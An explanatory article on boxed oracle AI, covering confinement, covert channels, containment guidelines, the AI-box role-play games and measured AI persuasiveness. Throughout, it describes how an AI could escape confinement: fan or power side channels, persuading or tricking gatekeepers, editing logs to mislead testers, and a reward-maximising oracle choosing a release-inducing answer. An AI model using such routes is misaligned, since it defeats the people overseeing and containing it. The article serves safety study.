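# Escape from the box and the oracle AI designs of 2017 to 2020 that assumed a secure one

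## What are an oracle, a box and an escape?

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that its builders intend to affect the world only by answering questions. It has no robot arm, bank account or internet connection, and people decide what to do with its answers. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The box is the set of physical, software and procedural barriers that should stop the oracle from affecting the world except through permitted channels.

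Between 2017 and 2020, several researchers published oracle designs that assumed a secure box and focused on the system's incentives. By then, critics had argued for years that boxes leak and that a clever enough AI could talk people into opening them. Whether the designs met those criticisms depends on exactly what the researchers assumed.

### A forecaster in the basement

A water company could keep a very capable forecasting machine in a locked basement room with no network cable. Once a quarter, an engineer would type in a question, such as how full the reservoir will be in ninety days, and a printer in the wall would produce a number and a paragraph of reasons.

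The machine is the oracle. The box is the room, the missing cable and the company's rules about who may go in. The printer is the answer channel, the one permitted path for an oracle's output to reach people. Any other path out of the room is a side channel, such as the electricity meter. The machine draws more current when it works harder, so anyone who reads the meter learns a little about what is going on inside. If the machine varied its workload on purpose to send a message, the meter would be a covert channel. The gatekeeper is the engineer, who talks to the machine and can release it.

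The terms "reward" and "episode" come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act so as to raise a numerical score, called the reward. After ninety days the company compares the forecast with the real water level and gives a higher reward the closer the two are. That ends the episode, which is one run of the system, from the question until the reward is final. An episodic system pursues only the current episode's reward, so it has no reason to spoil this quarter's forecast for the sake of next year's.

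The machine escapes if it gains influence that its keepers did not authorise, through a side channel or because an answer led someone to release it. A program that gains control of the company's sluice gates this way has escaped, even if it still runs on the same hardware in the basement.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, worried that a superintelligent system could steer the future by flawed goals. Solving this problem in general had proved harder than people expected, so they looked at oracles as a narrower approach. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, rates oracles as strictly safer than general AIs, but notes that people remain open to traps and social engineering (manipulating people into breaching security). Total imprisonment also has a drawback, which *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent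 Machines* (2024) takes from the philosopher David Chalmers. A machine that is not allowed to know anything about the real world cannot help with any real problem.

### From leaking programs to escaping AIs

Much of the vocabulary comes from computer security, including a three-page note by Butler Lampson of Xerox's Palo Alto research centre, *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973). Lampson considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data, as a small firm might run a rented tax program on its accounts. He called the program the service. If the service does its job badly, the wrong output is evidence, and the customer can ask for compensation. The service could also pass the data to the program's owner, generally without leaving any sign. Lampson called the problem of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

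Lampson's list of possible leaks begins with obvious ones, such as the service saving a file where its owner can find it or sending him a message. The bill is a less obvious leak, because the owner must receive a copy and the service can encode data in the amount it charges. A strict format for bills cuts this leak to a few bits or tens of bits (a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer), but Lampson thought eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures.

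A service can leak data even if it is only allowed to read files. Some systems lock a file while a program has it open, so that no other program can write to it. The service opens the file to signal a one and closes it to signal a zero. An accomplice program tries to open the same file and learns the bit from whether it is locked. Two more files, used as clocks, keep the programs in step so that they can pass a stream of data. The service can also vary its load on the computer while a program running alongside watches the system slow down and speed up. Like the meter in the basement, this channel is noisy and may be very slow. But Lampson pointed out that suitable coding will get a message through reliably however small the effect, as long as it is not zero.

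Lampson sorted the paths into storage that outsiders can read, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended to carry information at all. The simplest rule against all of them is total isolation: the confined program may call on no other program. He dismissed it as impractical, because even routine requests to the operating system can leak. His more usable rules were these:

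- Transitivity: if a confined program calls a program that the customer does not trust, that program must run under confinement too.
- Masking: the customer determines everything that the confined program feeds into legitimate and covert channels.
- Enforcement: the operating system makes the program's effect on covert channels match what the customer specified, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk traffic.

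Where enforcement takes too many resources, a customer who can tolerate some leakage may accept a limit on how much information the covert channels can carry. Lampson was fairly hopeful, though he doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

The oracle designs of 2017 place a similar limit on the capacity of the answer channel. Masking, however, works poorly for an oracle's answers. A customer can work out the bill from a published price list and send it to the service to accept or reject, much as industrial buyers do with purchase orders, but nobody who needs an oracle can work out its answer in advance. The keepers therefore have to let through content they did not choose, and can restrict only its form.

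In *Leakproofing the singularity*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2012) replaced the untrusted program with an AI. He was replying to Chalmers, who had asked how to keep a superintelligent system from leaking out of a simulated world. Yampolskiy defined the AI confinement problem as the challenge of restricting an AI to an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, without authorisation from a "confinement authority". An AI that breaks this confinement has escaped.

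Confining an AI differs from confining the program Lampson described. His service leaks to an owner outside who knows the code, but an AI may have no accomplice and would have to find people or machines that respond to its output. Lampson also worried only about data going out, whereas an exchange with an AI runs in both directions. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey that applies Lampson's rules to AI, lists inward leaks among the dangers, since knowledge of the outside world could help a system find a weakness to exploit. Leaks can also do harm beyond the loss of secrecy. Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that even a small leak can do serious harm, because a capable sender can use its one bit for whatever does the most damage.

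The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, treat boxing, containment and confinement as the same thing. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), confinement covers measures built into the AI system, such as a metal case that blocks its radio emissions, and containment also includes measures in the outside world, such as enforcement. Under either usage, a box requires more than physically disconnecting the AI from the internet. Babcock and colleagues note that disconnection does not protect the tests that researchers run on an AI, the systems that monitor it or the hardware it runs on.

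### Two routes out

An AI can escape through a side channel that nobody permitted or through the answers it is allowed to give. On the side-channel route, information or influence leaves through the meter, a software flaw or hardware that no one thought of as a transmitter. Yampolskiy's essay for general readers, *The AI containment problem*, gives the example of an AI that uses its processor's cooling fan to send Morse code. On the answer route, every barrier works as designed, but the answer persuades or misleads someone into releasing the AI or doing its work. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* gives the example of an AI that offers a guard a cure for a relative's incurable disease in exchange for freedom.

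Closing one of these routes leaves the other open. Suppose the water company discovers the problem with the meter, runs the machine off a battery, lines the walls with metal and stops every other side channel as well. The next printout contains a forecast, some reasons, and a remark that the error would halve if the machine had live readings from the gauges upstream. The engineer has just been through a dry summer and a bad forecast, and her manager is asking questions, so she runs a cable down to the basement. Or she leaves the machine unconnected but opens the sluices because the printout recommends it, which may be exactly what the machine would have done if it were connected to them.

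The opposite repair fails in the same way. If the company put the machine back on the mains and cut the printout to a single digit, the machine would have very little room for persuasion, but the meter would still carry whatever it carried before.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote in a July 2002 mailing-list message, *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, that an AI could get into the minds of the people around it even if it respected every digital and physical precaution. He was answering people who proposed to keep an AI boxed until it had convinced them that it was friendly.

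The answer route does not quite fit Yampolskiy's definition of escape. The confinement authority authorised the printer, and the engineer with the cable may well be that authority or act for it, so on a literal reading nothing unauthorised has happened. Yampolskiy can hardly have meant this, since he counted social engineering among the attacks on confinement, but the problem is a reason to define escape by the influence the AI gains rather than by the message that crosses the boundary. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* requires that neither the way a contained machine computes nor the output it delivers encode or entail a leak of classified information. These two conditions keep the two paths separate, although a persuasive lie could satisfy both and still get someone to let the machine out.

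An answer can also change the world in harmful ways that nobody asked for while the oracle stays in its box. If the company publishes a forecast of shortage and every household fills its bathtub, the reservoir drops and the forecast comes closer to true because people read it, which makes it a self-confirming prediction. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that an oracle programmed to give the answer most likely to come true, and free to choose its wording, may well pick wording that brings the result about.

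*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes the answer route with a simple model. An oracle that has just received a question chooses one output from the set {*o*₁, *o*₂, …, *o*ₙ, *e*}. Each of the ordinary outputs, *o*₁ to *o*ₙ, ends the episode with less than the maximum reward. The output *e* eventually leads to the oracle's release, which brings the maximum reward. An oracle that maximises reward and can predict these outcomes will choose *e* whatever the question was.

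Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately leave open what *e* contains and why it works on people. Nobody knows how easy it is to manipulate people through answers, so they assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one output succeeds. They reason that a design that is safe in the hardest case is also safe in easier ones. By contrast, they suppose for the sake of argument that the boxing is perfect, which rules out escape through side channels. They observe that a problem remains because the AI can still affect the world through its answers. A box of this kind, whose security the design assumes rather than provides, is called an assumed box.

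### From the role-plays to the designs

The dispute over boxes was about fifteen years old when these designs appeared. In March and July 2002, Yudkowsky played a boxed AI in two text-chat role-plays and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into letting him out. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that a truly leakproof system was "impossible, or at least pointless". Yampolskiy's confinement paper appeared in 2012, as did *Thinking inside the box*, which concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but was still potentially dangerous. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) addressed how to test AIs that might themselves be a security risk, and their July 2017 guidelines described containment as a tool for testing and development, not a long-term solution. That November, Armstrong and O'Rourke published the counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only when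 nobody reads its answer, and the low-bandwidth oracle, which must choose from a short list or keep its answer below a set length. BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) followed in May 2019. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) put the operator in a sealed room with the system, which could earn no more reward in the episode once the door opened. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeated Chalmers's verdict and still considered boxing unlikely to succeed.

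## Why did early analysts doubt that a box could be leakproof?

Chalmers considered boxes because of the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines slightly more intelligent than people design better machines, which then design even better ones. In 2010 he suggested first creating such systems in a virtual world, a computer simulation where they could act freely without affecting anything outside. If nothing could leak out, people could watch the systems in many settings before deciding whether to give them access to the real world.

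He then argued that nobody can have such a simulation, or at least that nobody would want one. His argument has four premises:

1. A system is useful or interesting only if it has some effect on us, and at a minimum we have to observe it.
2. Observing it lets information out of the simulation, and that information affects the observers.
3. The observers can release the system, for example by connecting it to the internet.
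4. A system far more intelligent than people could work out what would lead the observers to release it.

The first two premises are enough to show that a simulation from which nothing leaks is pointless. Adding the other two, Chalmers concluded that a superintelligence that wants to leave its virtual world almost certainly will. Even without a conversation, he thought, a system with access to human texts could model human psychology and behave in whatever way would get its observers to release it. The keepers would therefore also have to stop information from leaking in, which is hard because the design of the simulated world already contains hints about its designers.

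The first half of the argument is sound, but it shows very little about escape because "leak" here means any information that leaves the box. Even the water company's reservoir forecast, the output the system was meant to produce, counts as a leak. The danger depends entirely on the fourth premise, a prediction about a machine that nobody had built, for which Chalmers offered little evidence beyond a footnote about Yudkowsky's role-plays. The conclusion also does not cover an oracle that has no goal of leaving the box.

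Chalmers himself did not conclude that boxes are useless. He thought the prospects were better with early systems, which people might observe for a while without giving them control over our world. He called this almost certainly safer than giving an AI a physical body, and recommended that people build AI in virtual worlds despite the extra computing power it would take. If the systems turned out badly, people could slow the simulation down while they worked on others. (Switching it off might be out of the question, because if the systems were conscious he thought this would be a form of genocide.)

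### Walls and procedures

The Oxford researchers who wrote about oracles in 2012 worried much more about an oracle manipulating people than about it breaking through physical barriers. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to *Thinking inside the box*, says that a well-designed physical box would prevent every escape except by social engineering. The box might be a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, containing inert gas or a vacuum. The keepers could surround it with explosives that a gatekeeper can set off, and bury it in a concrete bunker. The oracle would have no manipulators and little or no control over anything with moving parts, so that it could not start making things. The group preferred crude barriers to sophisticated ones because an oracle might hack an advanced electronic lock but could not break down a wall without limbs.

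They expected less from procedures:

- Resetting the oracle after each run prevents some kinds of long-term plan, but not a plan that fits into a single run.
- Running it on virtual machines (simulated computers) inside other virtual machines adds fake levels of reality, which helps if the oracle is a technical system that gets only technical questions.
- Restricting what it learns is probably less useful, because a superintelligence could deduce a great deal from any question, and the keepers could not know how much they had given away.
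- Leaving a temptation where the oracle must not go, to see whether it obeys, is a good test early in development. A superintelligence would recognise the trap. The researchers compared this to the apple in the Garden of Eden, which is a worthwhile test only while Adam and Eve are dumb.

The group put more trust in spot checks. The keepers would ask only questions that people could eventually answer for themselves, then check a random selection of the oracle's answers. The researchers thought that a thousand such checks would give a pretty good estimate of the oracle's trustworthiness, however many questions it answered. But a thousand correct answers are compatible, at 95% confidence, with about three bad answers in every thousand. That rate might be acceptable for a weather service, but an oracle that needs only one bad answer to get out could save it for the right moment, and a random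 check would probably miss it.

Early analysts concluded that boxing does not make a superintelligence safe but is still worth doing. An oracle could offer its keepers brilliant technology with hidden defects, or become so important to the economy that nobody dared to turn it off, and confinement would prevent neither. Physical precautions would still block the many clever escapes available to a machine that can manufacture things. A safe oracle should also be easier to specify than a safe autonomous AI. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to have different values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately.

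The researchers also thought that people probably already had a good idea of how to contain an oracle physically, so further study would gain most from work on the oracle's motives. Armstrong's 2017 designs follow the same priorities, since they assume perfect boxing and focus on the reward.

### Channels that nobody designed

The Oxford group's confidence in physical boxes is justified only if the keepers can find every way out. Yampolskiy describes covert channels as channels the confinement's designers did not anticipate. Under that definition, no designer can list them all, because any channel on the list has been anticipated.

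Hardware is the main reason such channels keep turning up. Engineers specify what a chip should compute, but a real chip also draws current, gives off heat and radio waves, and takes a certain amount of time for each step. A program that controls what the chip computes also has some control over these effects. *Side-channels*, an online discussion of what an attacker inside or outside a computer can do, points out that almost every physical event radiates information in all directions. Distance is the best defence but is far from perfect, because timing information can travel a long way. A commenter on *Side-channels* added that engineers have mostly patched the known leaks in modern processors, but that their track record suggests there are plenty of unknown ones.

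Yampolskiy's example of a cooling fan that sends Morse code works on real machines. In 2016, Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel used the fan noise of a computer with no network connection or loudspeakers to send data to a phone in the same room. They reached up to 900 bits an hour, or roughly a hundred characters of text, which is fast enough to steal a password but too slow for large amounts of data.

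The keepers can block this channel now that they know about it. The Oxford group's airless cage would do so, because sound does not travel through a vacuum. But a fan cannot cool anything in a vacuum, so the heat would have to leave the cage another way. The AI's answer also has to leave, and either could provide another channel. The keepers have to find every usable channel because the AI needs only one.

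The experiment does leave out a difficulty that a boxed AI would face. Guri's team controlled the software on both the computer and the phone, so somebody was listening who knew what to listen for. An AI with no accomplice might hum away in Morse code for years without anyone noticing. Schroeder de Witt gives a more exact account of when this matters. He argues that a limit on how much information leaks is also a limit on the harm only if at least one of three further conditions holds:

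- The sender does not choose strategically what to leak.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on the same damaging fact.
- The channel is too small to carry even the most damaging fact.

A lone oracle may well meet the condition about shared knowledge. But two AI systems trained on similar human writing could have a lot of knowledge in common without any prior contact, so the keepers would also have to consider which other machines could receive the oracle's signals.

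Yampolskiy responded in 2012 with a set of overlapping restrictions. Hot Air's *To avoid doom, humanity must build a prison for dangerous artificial intelligence* (2012), a blog post that relays a news report on his work, describes a virtual machine that keeps the AI away from the computer's real fan, a computer without internet access, and, as a last resort, a slower processor. His protocol also left supervision, maintenance and conversation to unintelligent programs that had no option to release the AI. Nobody can bribe or frighten such a program, though it may have bugs. Important parts of the AI would stay encrypted so that it could run them but not study them, and the protocol restricted the questions people could ask, to keep hidden messages out of the answers.

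Yampolskiy believed that the part of the protocol governing communication was verifiably secure against leaks, even if the AI knew all its rules. He claimed much less for confinement as a whole. He wrote only that the protocol "might delay" the harm, and in his later essay he called long-term, secure confinement unlikely and hoped to give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution. The two claims are compatible, since a rule about answers can be secure without preventing leaks through the fan. But the protocol does not supply a permanent solution, so the delay is useful only if somebody uses it to find one.

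### What a container has to do

*The AGI Containment Problem* is about testing an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, before anyone uses it. The container has to protect the tests as well as the world outside. It should run only the code the researchers intend, where they intend it, with no unexpected channels in or out. Log files have to be accurate, resets have to work, and the researchers should be able to reproduce a run. The container also needs reliable tripwires, monitors that shut the system down when they detect something abnormal.

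A container fails if the AGI inside can edit its own logs, even if it cannot break out, because the researchers may release the AGI based on a false test result.

Babcock and colleagues based their list of threats on what the AI might be good at. A system that is good at planning and hacking might escape through software flaws. One skilled at technology research could find unexpected side channels, and one skilled at manipulation could get the staff to let it out. A system with other strengths could make compelling offers or threats. The researchers also listed threats from people. An employee might release the AI for ideological reasons, and a laboratory with a working prototype would attract spies.

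They mention some exotic attacks from the speculative literature, such as log files that hack the brains of the people who read them, but a search of a public database of security flaws worried them more. They looked at major virtualisation and sandboxing products, which isolate one program from the rest of a computer, and every one had at least one critical vulnerability discovered in the previous two years. The rate of discovery suggested that many more remained. This weakens Yampolskiy's plan to keep the AI away from the fan with a virtual machine, since the virtual machine is itself a program with bugs.

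The permitted channel can have flaws of this kind too. A malformed picture can make the program that displays it run code hidden in the file. Even plain text can be unsafe to display on a terminal, because terminals treat certain character sequences as commands. The printer in the water company's basement receives its data from the forecasting machine, so the printer's software is part of the box, even if no one thought of it that way.

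The guidelines recommend several layers of different protections, so that one bug does not compromise the whole system. Intrusion detectors should watch the layers, so that developers can shut the AI down when it breaks through one, before it can build on that progress. If three layers each had a one-in-ten chance of failing, and the failures were independent, all three would fail only once in a thousand. Real layers are unlikely to be independent, because the same AI attacks all of them and they may share hardware. AI systems also need graphics processors for fast computation, and the researchers were particularly unsure about the software that drives them, which is very complicated and needs low-level access to the machine. People can also undo the protections, for instance by switching off a tripwire that keeps giving false alarms.

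Babcock and colleagues divide containment into three levels by cost:

| Level | Examples | Cost to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Firewalls, software sandboxes, virtual machines | Simple and convenient |
| Medium | Stopping the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs, extra supervision, special hardware | Modest, within the same order of magnitude |
| Heavy | A very inaccessible data centre, a few yes-or-no answers, a fully encrypted AI | So high that a team in a race would fall behind |

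A superintelligence would need heavy containment, which the researchers defined as containment that people have strong theoretical reasons to believe an AI cannot get around. They doubted that light measures would hold one, but they also expected competing developers to refuse to use heavy measures. This is a problem even if a nearly perfect box is technically possible, because the teams most likely to build a dangerous system first may be the least willing to use such a box.

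Neither containment paper claims to have a perfect box. The 2017 guidelines note that people commonly call perfect security impossible, and argue that it is important to get very close to it when the opponent is superhuman. They aim for a design that people could eventually trust, after long review by many independent experts. The designers' own confidence counts for little, because anyone can invent a security system that he himself cannot break.

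### Encrypting the AI

In December 2010 Paul Christiano, later a prominent researcher on AI alignment, proposed on LessWrong that people could run a dangerous AI under homomorphic encryption, a heavy measure that would deal with many side channels at once. Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with data that stays encrypted. For example, a computer given the encrypted forms of 3 and 4 can return the encrypted form of 7 without decrypting any of the three numbers. Only the holder of the secret key can read the result. Craig Gentry had published the first scheme that could do this for any calculation a year earlier.

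In Christiano's scheme, the whole AI would run this way:

1. The keepers encrypt the AI and its input.
2. A computer carries out a fixed series of operations on the encrypted data, which looks like random noise to anyone without the key.
3. The keyholder decrypts the final output and nothing else.

Suppose the reservoir forecaster tries to send a message through the electricity meter. Under encryption, the computer performs the same operations whatever the forecaster is computing, and the forecaster does not control how the data is scrambled. The meter's readings still change, but the forecaster cannot encode a message in them. Nor can it send one through the fan or the timing of the processor. Software flaws in the outer computer also become much harder to exploit, because that computer never reads the AI's data as instructions or text. A thief who copied the running program could not make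 sense of it without the key.

Encryption closes many channels at once, without anyone having to list them first. But it relies on correct software and on the mathematical assumptions behind the encryption, and it requires an extremely large amount of extra computation.

Encrypting the AI also leaves its answers as a possible way out, because somebody has to decrypt and read them. The machine that decrypts and displays the answers handles unencrypted data, so it needs its own box. The keyholder becomes the gatekeeper, and anyone who persuades her to decrypt the AI itself, and not only its answers, has opened the box.

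Another drawback of encryption is that even the keepers cannot read the AI's thoughts without decrypting them. This would interfere with the tripwires that Babcock and colleagues discuss, which would monitor an AI's thoughts for signs that it was planning to deceive its developers. The keepers could run the tripwire under the same encryption, but then they would need to trust one more program that they cannot monitor.

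### Does mathematics rule out containment?

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021, first circulated in 2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues offered what looks like a much stronger reason for doubt. They argue that total containment is impossible in principle because of the limits of computation.

The argument relies on the halting problem. Some programs finish, and others run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can take *every* possible program and input and always report correctly, in a finite time, which of the two will happen. Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect detector of harm would have to do exactly that:

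1. Suppose that a program called Harm exists. Given any program *R* and any input *D*, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running *R* on *D* would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Build a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs *T* on *I* in isolation, where it can do no damage. If that run finishes, HaltHarm then does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm therefore does harm if *T* halts on *I*, and does no harm if *T* runs forever.
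4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. The answer is "true" exactly when *T* halts on *I*, so Harm has solved the halting problem for *T* and *I*.
5. Since this works for every *T* and *I*, and Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem in general, Harm cannot exist.

The researchers call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. They assume that a superintelligence can simulate any program, that its input can be as complex as the state of the world, and that it can perform at least one harmful operation. A controller would then have to compute Harm to decide what to allow, and no controller can do that in every case.

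The proof is correct, but it rules out only a method that works for every program. Anyone can check that a program whose only instruction is to print the number 7 will halt. The same paper acknowledges that many individual programs remain predictable despite Turing's result.

Its own illustration makes the difference clear. A busy beaver is a very simple machine that starts with a blank tape, writes as many symbols as any machine of its size can, and then stops. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size. When the paper appeared, mathematicians had not settled the case of machines with only five internal states. The best known candidate wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other machines were still in doubt. Alfonseca and colleagues suggested that judging a superintelligence must be harder still. Then in 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge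 proved, with a computer checking the proof, that the old candidate was indeed the winner. The general problem remains undecidable, and people solved this case of it anyway. (It took them 35 years from the discovery of the candidate, for a machine with five states, so this is only mildly encouraging.)

The definition of containment also demands much more than a secure box needs, because the controller must stop all harmful programs and allow all harmless ones. Given the precise definition of harm that the proof assumes, a controller could allow only the programs it can prove harmless and stop the rest. It would wrongly stop many harmless programs but let no harmful one through, and Turing's theorem does not rule this out. A time limit also changes the problem. No method can always determine whether a program will ever halt, but running it for a million steps shows whether it halts within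 that limit.

Most of a box works without predicting harm. A missing network cable stops every message that would have used it, without any analysis of the program that tried to send it. The proof assumes that the machine has a harmful operation available, but a box is meant to remove such operations. Alfonseca and colleagues begin by supposing that people can contain a superintelligence perfectly while they test it, and then ask whether the tests could guarantee that it is safe to let out. Their theorem is a good reason not to expect a universal test for release. Yampolskiy had already concluded in 2012 that people should never let an AI out of its box, and anyone who follows that advice does not need the test.

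Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. Engineers already verify restricted kinds of program, for example in train scheduling, but the researchers argue that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems like epidemics and poverty, which need general programs that take in the state of the world. This is a serious objection to verifying the AI, but a much weaker one to verifying the container, which engineers can keep small and simple however complicated the AI becomes. The researchers also point out that people run billions of programs every day with no proof of safety and are confident for practical purposes, but that it is not obvious the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence. That seems right, but the answer depends on how capable the system is and how well people have built its box, and the proof has no premise about either.

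## What did the AI-box role-play experiments show?

The role-plays that Chalmers cited in his footnote grew out of an argument Yudkowsky kept having with people who wanted to box an AI. He would warn that the AI would talk them into releasing it, and they would reply that they could just refuse. In 2002 he offered to test this by playing the AI himself, and to pay $10 if he failed to talk his opponent into releasing him.

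### The rules of the game

Yudkowsky published a protocol after the second game. The first two games had only two agreed rules, secrecy and a two-hour minimum, though he says he followed the later protocol's rules for the AI's player in both. Under the protocol, the players meet in a private text channel and talk for at least two hours. Gatekeepers may resolve in advance to refuse to release the AI whatever happens. They can use logic, ignore it or drop out of character, as long as they keep talking. The AI's player may lie, and may promise or threaten anything within the story, but may not offer the gatekeeper anything real, such as $100 after the game.

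Several of the rules make the AI's job easier. The gatekeeper must decide alone. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI's player can declare that the AI has supplied one and can decide how any test of it turns out. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI's player can declare that the week has passed.

The definition of a release favours the gatekeeper. Only a deliberate, voluntary decision to let the AI out counts, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words does not. The AI also does not win if the gatekeeper accepts the blueprint of a dangerous machine. Allowing a limited internet connection that a real AI could obviously exploit does not count either, so the water company's engineer, who ran a cable down to the basement, would have won as gatekeeper.

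Both players must also keep everything but the result secret. Yudkowsky explained in July 2002 that he did not want people to read a transcript and decide that they would not have been convinced. His concern has some merit, because a good persuader chooses arguments for a particular person. A reader who can resist the arguments in one transcript might still lose to the person who made them.

### Who won

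Yudkowsky won both games in 2002, against Nathan Russell and David McFadzean, with $10 and then $20 at stake. People then began to offer him thousands of dollars if he could talk them into releasing the AI. In his essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reports that he played three more games for such stakes, winning the first and losing the other two. He stopped because he did not like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

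Yudkowsky won three of his five games. Some people have concluded that his methods fail once gatekeepers have real money to lose. That may be true, but five games are weak evidence for it. Even if the stakes made no difference, someone who won three of the five would have won both low-stakes games 30% of the time. The opponents also changed, and Yudkowsky thought the later ones were merely curious, not sincerely convinced that even a superhuman AI could not persuade them.

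The best-documented game by anyone else is one that the LessWrong user Tuxedage described in September 2013 in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. The title is a little misleading, because Tuxedage won the first of the two games as the gatekeeper, and only the second, against a user called SoundLogic, ended with an AI getting out. Tuxedage had lost an earlier game as the AI, soon lost two more, and by the end of 2013 reported a record of three wins and three losses.

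Tuxedage had also changed the rules. Yudkowsky's protocol let a gatekeeper type "k" after every message or look at Facebook during the game, and Tuxedage banned both. The ban may well be closer to the spirit of the exercise, but it removes the gatekeeper's easiest defence.

Other reports are less detailed. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a game in which the gatekeeper released the AI. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player failed to get out, against a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. J. Corwin ran an early series and described it on a mailing list in July 2002. One of Tuxedage's readers recalled what seems to be this series, but warned that the memory was "extremely fallible". In that account, every gatekeeper let the AI out except a fundamentalist Christian woman, who considered artificial intelligence immoral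 and at some point refused to discuss it further.

All these figures come from the players' own reports. The rules ask the losing side to announce the result, so a gatekeeper who gave in has to say so publicly. A third person read the log of the SoundLogic game and confirmed that the players had followed the rules, but no outsider seems to have checked the other games.

### What the games are evidence for

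Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Even if the gatekeepers in his five games had been a random sample, three wins would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample was far from random, because his policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine being persuaded, and his later opponents volunteered because the game intrigued them. SoundLogic wanted to play out of curiosity about which arguments could possibly work, a motive that would be undesirable in a real guard.

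No one kept a register of games. Yudkowsky suggested that players announce each game in a public forum beforehand, which would have revealed how many had unremarkable outcomes. Tuxedage, who knew of many games, thought that a gatekeeper should win by default and called the exceptions a statistical anomaly.

*AI-box experiment*, a hostile wiki article, describes a tactic that works even on a gatekeeper who has dropped out of character. The AI's player argues that a release would get more people to worry about dangerous AI, so anyone who shares that worry ought to lose on purpose. A gatekeeper could sincerely accept this argument, but the loss would be no evidence of how the keeper of a real AI would act. Yudkowsky says he used no clever trick and "just did it the hard way", but without a transcript nobody can tell which kind of argument won.

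The gatekeepers also faced no danger. Someone guarding a real superintelligence would have a far stronger reason to refuse than the loss of $10. But a real AI could also offer far more, such as a cure for cancer that might work, and it would have months or years to persuade the guard. It's hard to say which difference matters more. Having a human play the AI was a clearer handicap for that side, and it is the main reason to take the wins seriously. If an ordinary person can sometimes persuade a gatekeeper in an evening, something much better at persuasion could presumably do so more often.

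The games do support the narrow claim that some people who have firmly decided not to release an AI will change their minds because of a text conversation. One honest win is enough to establish this, so the tiny sample hardly matters. Such a win also contradicts the claim of the people Yudkowsky was arguing with, who had said there was no chance of persuading them.

The games do not show that a well-designed box would fail, because such a box would not let one person release the AI after one conversation. Yudkowsky listed variants with several gatekeepers, all or most of whom the AI would have to convince, and left them for others to try. People often claim more than the games show. *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018), which considers whether humanity could safely open a message from aliens that contained an AI, says that "even well-designed boxes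 are useless" because a sufficiently intelligent AI will persuade or trick its keepers. The paper attributes this to current research, citing Armstrong among others, but the Oxford group's 2012 verdict on oracles was much milder.

Asked afterwards whether the decision to release the AI still seemed right, SoundLogic said no and described it as a phase that Tuxedage had induced. Another simple precaution, a rule that a release takes effect only if the gatekeeper still wants it a month later, might have prevented this one. However, Yudkowsky's protocol lets the AI's player skip such a delay.

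### How persuasive is AI, when someone measures it?

Much better evidence now exists about how well AI persuades people, although the people in these studies were not trying to keep an AI in a box. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy on a scale of 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was an AI or a human. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

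The human persuaders had every encouragement. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, chose the issues themselves, and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The top prize was £1,000. The AI systems still did better than every group:

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (points) | AI's additional shift (points) |
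|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. Among people who had opposed the policy, whose position is closer to a gatekeeper's, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

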